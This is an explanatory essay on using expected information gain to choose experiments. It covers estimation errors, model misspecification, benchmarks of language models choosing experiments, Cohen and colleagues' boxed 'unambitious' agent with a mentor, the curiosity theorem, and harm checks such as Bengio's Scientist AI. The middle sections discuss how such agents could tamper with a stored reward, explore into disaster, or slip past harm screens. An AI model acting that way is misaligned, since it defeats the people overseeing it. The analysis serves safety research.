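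*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains a language model to choose experiments, using estimated information gain as the reward, and finds that the information-gathering behavior carries over to subjects the model wasn't trained on. Habits the model learns from errors in the estimate might carry over too.

### A cap that nobody intended

A small change to nested Monte Carlo prevents the enormous scores. In *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (2019), Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues include the hypothesis that produced the result among the comparisons. The denominator then tends to be too large instead of too small, and the estimate becomes a lower bound on the true gain. They call the bound *contrastive* because the other hypotheses serve as contrasts to the original one.

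With L comparisons plus the original, the denominator is an average of L + 1 terms, one of which is p(y | h). It can't be smaller than p(y | h)/(L + 1), so the ratio can't exceed L + 1, and

contrastive score ≤ log₂(L + 1)

For the million plots and ten comparisons, the contrastive score averages 0.93 bits instead of 1,170.

The cap applies to every design, however many copies it involves. With 127 comparisons, the cap is 7 bits, which would hide most of the difference between the 15-bit release and the 6.6-bit fenced trial in the average-height example. With 1,023 comparisons, the release that created 1,000 bits of uncertainty about which valleys the grass would reach could score at most 10 bits.

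But 10 bits would still exceed the one bit available from a drought trial. Engineers also want to remove the cap. *Upper and Lower Mutual Information Bounds* explains that the number of comparisons needed to measure a gain accurately grows exponentially with the size of the gain, so a team that wants better estimates will use more comparisons. About a million comparisons raise the cap to 20 bits, which is above the 15 bits from the release. A faster computer could therefore make a selector favor releases that it used to rank about equal to fenced trials.

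Estimates can be least certain for the designs that look best. In one test of Deep Adaptive Design, Foster and colleagues looked for two hidden sources of a signal and calculated both a lower and an upper bound on the gain. For randomly placed measurements the bounds were 8.30 and 8.32. For their trained policy, which gained the most, they were 10.9 and 12.4. (These figures use natural logarithms, so one unit is 1.44 bits.)

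### Picking the largest of many noisy scores

Suppose a selector scores a million designs and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The largest of a million such errors is about 0.49 bits on average. If every design truly provides 0.99 bits, the top-scoring design will score about 1.48 bits.

These errors determine the ranking on a plateau, where the true differences are under 0.01 bits. The selector would rank a release worth 1.00 bits above a contained trial worth 0.99 bits only 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

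Noise in the scores can even help. Suppose 1% of the million designs are releases worth 1.00 bits and the rest are contained trials worth 0.99. A selector that always picked the highest score would pick a release every time if the scores were perfect. With errors of 0.1 bits, it would pick a release only about 1.6% of the time, because contained trials are so much more numerous that one of them is usually overestimated enough to score highest.

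This depends on the errors being equally large for both kinds of design. If the errors for releases have a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, the most overrated of the 10,000 releases will score about 0.77 bits too high, against 0.49 for the most overrated contained trial. The selector will then almost certainly pick a release, even if releases are actually worth slightly less. Picking the highest score favors designs whose scores are poorly known, and these probably include releases of a spreading artifact.

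Rescoring the leading designs with fresh simulations would reveal most of those that scored well by chance, but it would miss errors built into a trained network, because they would recur. Ranking designs correctly on the plateau would also take much more computing. Reducing the errors from 0.1 bits to 0.001 would take 10,000 times as many simulations for an ordinary average, and about a million times as much computing for nested Monte Carlo.

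Finding the best of a million nearly equal designs is rarely worth that much effort. Adding a small penalty for each observation is an easier way to choose between them, because with a billion plants even a tiny penalty per plant adds up to far more than the errors in the estimated scores.

### Clipping scores at the ceiling

A designer who knows the ceiling can remove impossible scores by replacing any score above the ceiling with the ceiling. This is called *clipping*, and it takes little effort. The million-plot trial that scored 1,170 bits would then score 1 bit, the same as any other trial that appeared to answer the question.

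Clipping scores at 1 bit can leave many designs tied. Among a million designs worth 0.99 bits each, with estimation errors of 0.1 bits, about 460,000 would score above 1 bit and so be tied. The designer could then have the selector pick the smallest of them.

Clipping scores at the ceiling doesn't correct errors below it. Suppose ten thousand fenced plants provide 0.005 bits about whether one plant in a million is poisonous, and the selector estimates that a small release would provide 0.4 bits when it would provide only 0.01. Clipping at 1 bit, the ceiling for a yes-or-no question, leaves the 0.4 estimate unchanged. For a quantity on a continuous scale, there may be no finite ceiling.

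The selector should also clip only the average score, because clipping individual results would make it undervalue most searches for unlikely dangers. In the test for harm to bees, which the company thinks is 1% likely, a positive result is worth 6.6 bits, although the ceiling on the test's average score is 0.08. If software clipped each simulated result at 0.08 before averaging, the test would score 0.015 bits, less than a fifth of its true value.

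### When the model leaves something out

All of these repairs bring a score closer to the gain that the selector's model predicts. Foster (2021) points out in *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design* that classical Bayesian experimental design assumes the model is correct.

If the selector's model is wrong, it can collect data that never reveal the mistake. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* gives the example of fitting a straight line, where the highest-scoring measurements are always at the two ends of the range. A company that assumed its grass grew steadily taller with moisture would plant only in the driest and wettest soil. If the grass actually grew best in between, adding more plants at the ends would never show it.

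Copies of the same observation can give a very precise wrong answer. Suppose the unlabeled sack holds the 20 cm strain, but something about the site makes every plant 1.5 cm taller, and the company's model doesn't allow for this. The plants will average 21.5 cm, which is closer to the 22 cm strain.

| Plants measured | Chance of a wrong answer according to the model | Actual chance of a wrong answer |
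|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 60% |
| 4 | 16% | 69% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 87% |
| 100 | 3 in 10 million | 99.4% |

The company's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to almost zero, so the experiment succeeds by Lindley's measure. The total information gained stays within the ceiling and the returns diminish as expected, but each additional plant makes the company more likely to be wrong.

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data*, published in 2018, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how little a large sample is worth if some people are more likely to end up in it than others. Let f be the share of the population in the sample, and let ρ be the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity of interest. Then

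effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Meng estimated from a survey of the 2016 US presidential election that ρ was about −0.005 for people's stated intention to vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation this small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400.

The formula contains the share of the population sampled but not the number of observations. Suppose taller plants are slightly more likely to be noticed and measured, with a correlation of 0.005. If the company measures 1% of a billion plants, its ten million measurements are worth 400 random ones. If the grass spreads to a hundred billion plants and the company still measures ten million, they are worth 4. The sample gets worse as the grass spreads unless the company measures proportionally more plants.

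Valerie Bradley, Shiro Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues found such an effect in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. Their 2021 paper *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* compares three surveys with official counts. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses a week, gave reliable estimates. Bradley and colleagues show that a survey of 250,000 people can be no more accurate than a random sample of 10.

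A selector could easily have picked the wrong survey. Suppose its initial uncertainty about the vaccination rate has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the large survey has an unknown bias that is typically 10 points. The expected gains depend on whether its model includes that bias:

| Survey | Gain if the model ignores the bias | Gain if the model includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 self-selected responses | 7.2 bits | 0.85 bits |
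| 1,000 randomly chosen people | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |

The remedy is to include possible biases in the model, but somebody has to think of them first. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* reports that researchers have suggested only a few practical methods for limiting the damage from wrong models. A small independent check, such as growing a few plants at another site, would have caught the 1.5 cm error in the sack example. The selector would give no credit for such a check because, in its model, the site has no effect.

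### How well AI systems choose experiments

Early results were poor. In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi (2025) built ten simulated scientific problems and scored an AI system's experiments by expected information gain, and every approach tested struggled. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark compares each chosen experiment with the best of 100 random ones, so a system could score poorly because one of those 100 happened to be better. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) compared language models with 42 people in a game based on Battleship and found that many of the models struggled to ask informative questions. Adding Bayesian methods raised the expected information gain by up to 0.227 bits, to 94% of what was achievable with noisy answers.

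The largest recent test also favors explicit calculation. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used published data on cancer drugs, gene knockouts and genetic associations. In 512 cases from each field, a system could choose among 16 experiments to test whether a hypothesis was true.

| How the first experiment was chosen | Average information gained |
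|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 bits |
| By asking a language model | at most 0.062 bits |
| By estimating expected gain with trained models | 0.155 bits |

The models asked directly included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both of which now have stronger successors. Igoe and colleagues' own model, trained to give accurate probabilities, did no better than the others when asked to choose directly. It helped only when the researchers used its probabilities to calculate expected gain.

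The 0.155 bits measure a fall in uncertainty, which is not the same as getting closer to the truth. Confidence in the correct answer rose only slightly faster with the best method than with Claude Opus 5. The model that Igoe and colleagues used to measure the gains also overreacts to evidence, with updates about 2.4 times as large as the outcomes justified. Every model they tested overreacted, the worst by a factor of about eight.

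Overreaction would distort a selector's choice between narrow and broad experiments. In the earlier example, a release provides 0.01 bits about each of 1,000 questions, and a bench test settles one of them. If the selector's model doubled the weight of all evidence (in log-odds), the release would appear to provide about 39 bits instead of 10. The bench test would stay at 1 bit because it already provides all the information there is to gain about its question.

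Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, measured what happens when the calculation is accurate but the forecasts behind it are wrong. Each condition had 1,250 simulated tasks. In each task, a selector chose four of ten available tests to identify which of five explanations for a machine learning result was true. Guo added random errors to the selector's forecasts of the test results. Normal measurement noise was 0.22 on the same scale.

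| Typical forecast error | Correct with random tests | Correct with tests chosen by expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75.3% | 94.1% |
| 1.0 | 50.3% | 64.6% |

Choosing experiments by expected gain beat choosing them at random throughout, but its accuracy fell sharply once the forecasts were bad enough. The list always included the correct explanation, and Guo notes that the method cannot recover if that explanation is missing.

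Guo also tried a score based on how much the explanations' predictions of a test's result differ. It did about as well as expected gain, and with 100 explanations and 200 tests it took 10 microseconds to calculate instead of 58 milliseconds. But it assumes that all results are equally noisy. When the noise varied widely, it picked the same test as the exact version of its criterion only 26% of the time.

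*SlowLab* (2026) comes closest to the situation of a selector whose choices are hard to reverse, because it gives AI agents a simulated year of experiments they cannot undo. Three small, inexpensive language models scored close to the setting a grower would use anyway and well below an optimization program with built-in knowledge of the subject. Larger models might do better.

None of these tests included an experiment that copies itself, but they suggest that a selector's scores can easily be wrong by more than the hundredth of a bit that separates designs on a plateau.

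## What a finite stock of uncertainty guarantees over many experiments

A selector that can learn only a finite amount should have less and less reason to experiment over years of work. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter turned this idea into a theorem about a hypothetical AI agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), and gave a longer treatment in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). The theorem limits how likely the agent is to explore, which is a weaker guarantee than it first appears.

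### An agent that asks a person how to explore

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. When the operator opens the door, the episode ends. The agent tries to maximize only the current episode's reward, all of which the operator gives before anything outside the room can change. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that the agent has nothing to gain from power over the outside world.

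This argument has a gap. The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and somebody could alter that number later. The proposed remedy is a prior that penalizes models of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. The proof that this works covers only the long run and assumes that the dangerous models need more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer informal reasons for optimism about the period before that.

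The theorem about exploration doesn't depend on the sealed room. In some episodes a second person, the mentor, takes over and chooses every action while the agent learns from the results. Before each episode the agent calculates g, the information it expects to gain from handing over control, and does so with probability

p = min(1, η × g)

where η is a constant set by the designer. If η is 0.1 per bit, an episode that promises 2 bits has a 20% chance of going to the mentor.

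In the mentor scheme, expected information gain determines when to experiment, and a person decides which experiment to run. The generator proposed for the Scientist AI instead uses information gain to choose the experiment. If the seed company adopted the mentor scheme, its software could request a trial, but an agronomist would design it. Seeking information would lead to a release only if the agronomist chose one.

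### Why exploration fades

The theorem states that if you square the exploration probability for each episode and add up the squares, the total is finite on average, even over endless episodes. The proof runs as follows:

1. An episode's expected gain is at least p × g, because there is a probability p that the mentor takes over, and the other episodes cannot have a negative expected gain.
2. Since p is at most η × g, the gain g is at least p/η. The episode's expected gain is therefore at least p²/η.
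3. Expected gains add up across episodes, and their total cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, H.
4. So the squares add up to at most η × H on average.
5. That average is over the agent's own beliefs. If the true world and the true mentor together have prior probability w, they contribute w times their own average to it, and no other contribution is negative. In the true world, the average is therefore at most η × H / w.

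Suppose the agent starts with a million equally likely combinations of world and mentor, about 20 bits of uncertainty, and η is 0.1. The squared exploration probabilities then add up to at most 2, averaged over all the combinations. An episode with at least a 10% chance of exploration contributes at least 0.01, so there can be at most 200 such episodes on average. For any one combination, the last step allows up to 200 million, but at most 1% of the combinations can exceed 20,000 because the average is at most 200.

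Cohen and colleagues say the result essentially means that the exploration probability falls faster than 1/√i, where i is the episode number. Isolated episodes can be exceptions. After a long quiet period, a surprising result could raise the probability again.

The proof requires the prior to have finite entropy, which rules out the simplest universal prior. It also requires the true world and the true mentor to be among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this second requirement makes the agent hopelessly impractical, because it has to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

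If the truth is not among the hypotheses considered, w is zero and there is no bound. Suppose the company considers only two possibilities, that the new grass wins 80% of drought trials or that it wins 20%, but the site actually alternates between conditions that suit each variety, so the results alternate too. The company's confidence in the 80% hypothesis moves from 50% to 80% and back again forever. The expected gain from the next trial is 0.28 bits when confidence is at 50% and 0.18 bits when it is at 80%, so the incentive to explore never fades. After 1,000 trials the expected gains add up to 230 bits, on a question with 1 bit of uncertainty.

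### Exploration that never stops

Even when the assumptions hold, the number of explorations can be infinite while the sum of the squared exploration probabilities is finite. Suppose η is 1 and the mentor would provide 1 bit in the first episode, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The exploration probabilities are then the same numbers, and each episode's expected gain is the square of its probability.

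| Episodes | Expected number of explorations | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.550 bits |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.644 bits |
| 1 million | 14.4 | 1.645 bits |
| 1 billion | 21.3 | 1.645 bits |

The information levels off below 1.65 bits, while the number of explorations grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues use the same sequence in their work on asymptotically optimal agents to show that an agent can explore infinitely often even though its exploration probability goes to zero.

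The theorem limits how fast the number of explorations can grow. If the squares add up to at most S, the expected number of explorations in the first N episodes is at most √(N × S). With S = 2, the limit is about 141 in the first 10,000 episodes and 1,414 in the first million, so it falls from 1.4% of episodes to 0.14%.

A designer could keep the number of explorations finite by banning any whose gain falls below a minimum. With 20 bits of uncertainty and a minimum of 0.01 bits, the agent would explore at most 2,000 times on average. But a minimum gain, like a penalty per observation, can also rule out searches for rare events.

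### What happens to an agent that must try everything

 Curiosity destroys or incapacitates an *asymptotically optimal* agent, one whose performance in any computable world eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it then is. To prove this curiosity theorem, Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the true world brings nearly the maximum reward forever. They then show that the agent has to keep trying everything:

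1. Suppose an opportunity keeps recurring, but the agent takes a certain course of action only a limited number of times, say five.
2. Some computable world matches the true one exactly until the sixth try, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. An agent that never makes the sixth try has the same experiences in both worlds. In the second world it misses something much better every time the opportunity recurs, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.
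4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore take the course of action infinitely often.

If each try has at least some fixed chance of causing an event, the event eventually happens unless the opportunities stop. With a chance of one in 1,000, the probability that it has not happened is 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.005% after 10,000. So the agent eventually causes every event or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. If the event is the grass escaping, either the grass escapes or the agent loses any recurring chance to let it out.

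Both theorems apply to Inq, an agent that Cohen and colleagues designed to choose its own information-seeking experiments. Inq starts with finite entropy, its exploration probability goes to zero, and it is asymptotically optimal. The theorems are compatible because one limits how much information Inq can gain, while the other concerns the attempts it makes. Late explorations provide almost no information, but each can be as dangerous as the first.

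Neither theorem gives a timescale. Suppose every exploration carries a one-in-1,000 risk of disaster. If the probability of exploring in episode i were 1/i, the total risk would be only about 2% after a billion episodes and would reach 50% after roughly 10³⁰¹. If the probability were 1/i^0.51 instead, the squares of the probabilities would still have a finite sum, about 51, but the total risk would reach 50% within about 150,000 episodes.

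The boxed agent avoids the curiosity theorem because it only has to do as well as its mentor, so it doesn't have to try anything the mentor wouldn't. Cohen and colleagues built a similar agent, Mentee, that works without separate episodes. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of holding an inescapable trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor choose about 7% of its moves and scored better than the mentor. It also beat Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor's behavior, but Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee its safety overall, because it could still blunder into a disaster while pursuing reward.

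An agent can also stop exploring because more exploration would lower its expected reward. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that, with an even chance that the time never comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.59. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, trying it again would lower the expected average to 0.46 or less, so the agent should give up on it.

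### Harm per bit

Suppose the company has 20 bits of uncertainty and can resolve all of it with fenced trials that cost $1,000 per bit, for a total of $20,000. A release that provided 0.01 bits and caused a $500 million loss would cost $50 billion per bit, and the ceiling on total information doesn't rule it out. Diminishing returns raise the cost per bit further, because a release provides less information as the company's uncertainty shrinks but causes the same loss.

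A limit on the number of experiments is reassuring if the company can undo its mistakes. It is much less so if an experiment releases a grass that nobody can remove, because a single release is enough to cause lasting harm.

The ceiling can limit total harm if the selector also rejects any experiment whose expected harm exceeds a fixed amount, k, per bit of expected gain. Adding up all the experiments gives

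total expected harm ≤ k × H(prior)

If k is $10,000 per bit and there are 20 bits of uncertainty, the total allowance is at most $200,000, however many experiments the selector runs. A release offering 0.01 bits would have an allowance of $100. If that release carried even a one-in-10,000 chance of a $500 million loss, its expected cost from that risk would be $50,000, so the selector would reject it.

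This limit is an average, so an expected loss of $200,000 could still mean a 0.04% chance of losing $500 million. The limit also depends on the selector's own estimates of gain and harm, and it disappears if the prior has infinite entropy.

### A separate check for harm

The Scientist AI proposal leaves harm out of the score and screens experiments for it separately, so more expected information cannot offset an experiment's danger. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that an experiment would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and rejects the experiment if that probability is above a threshold. The threshold should be stricter when the estimate is uncertain.

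Checking an artifact that spreads requires predicting how far it will spread, which may be exactly what the experiment is meant to reveal. Suppose each plant leaves an average of either 0.95 or 1.05 new plants, the two averages are equally likely, and a large release would overrun the region in the second case. The release then has a 50% chance of causing harm, which any sensible threshold would exclude. With a threshold of 1%, the check would allow the release only once the company was 99% sure that the grass would die out. By then, finding out whether it spreads would provide only 0.08 bits of information.

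The check therefore removes most of the incentive to release something just to see whether it spreads. The incentive remains when the release would answer another question, such as whether the grass is ever poisonous, and the model wrongly assigns a high probability to the grass dying out. Because the same Scientist AI supplies both the theories for scoring and the estimate of harm, the check won't account for seeds that travel on trucks if the AI has missed them.

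Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety case for the Predictor does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. It defines safety relative to what the Predictor's data justify believing, which may differ from the truth. A new kind of spreading artifact is a hard case for such a system because nobody has data on how earlier releases turned out.

One response is to rely on the most cautious plausible theory instead of averaging over all of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out when this gives a reliable upper limit on risk. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that each plant leaves 1.05 new ones on average, in which case a single escaped seed has a 9% chance of founding a lasting population. Averaging over the theories gives a risk of 0.9%, which is below a 1% threshold, but the cautious theory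 gives a risk of 9%.

It is difficult to decide which theories are plausible enough to count. Bengio and colleagues rank theories by probability and list each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The true theory stays on the list with at least 95% probability if α is below 5% of its prior probability. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α has to be below about 0.00005. If the true theory is 500 bits long and its prior is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, α has to be below about 10⁻¹⁵², and such an inclusive list would nearly always contain some theory that predicts disaster.

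Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulation. An agent made up to 25 choices among ten options with unknown payoffs, and a payoff above a certain level caused an explosion. With a low α, the check rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With a high α, the check rejected few options and the agent often exploded. It then usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50% chance of exploding.

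Even a check that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A selector that ran 100 experiments, each with a 1% risk, would have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. A limit on harm per bit avoids this problem because the allowances for all experiments add up to a fixed total.

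The check also depends on how the company records harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that "harm occurred" and "somebody recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate. If the company inspects only its own fields, the theory that the grass does no damage can fit the records as well as the theory that it is taking over distant roadsides.

The definition of harm matters too. The 2026 version withholds an output if it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answer. Suppose the limit is 1, in natural logarithms. If harm means that any invasive plant overruns the region, the probability might be 20% without the release and 30% with it. The log-odds rise by only 0.54, so the release passes. A fenced trial might fail if harm means that this particular grass overruns the region, because raising the probability from one in a million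 to one in 10,000 raises the log-odds by 4.6, even though the trial is much safer than the release.

Cohen and colleagues note that a person may never take certain dangerous actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even if that person wouldn't recognize the danger when shown them. This makes a mentor's task easier than a check's in one respect. An agronomist who designs ordinary trials may never think of a self-spreading one, but a check on a generator's proposals has to recognize the danger in designs no agronomist would have thought of.
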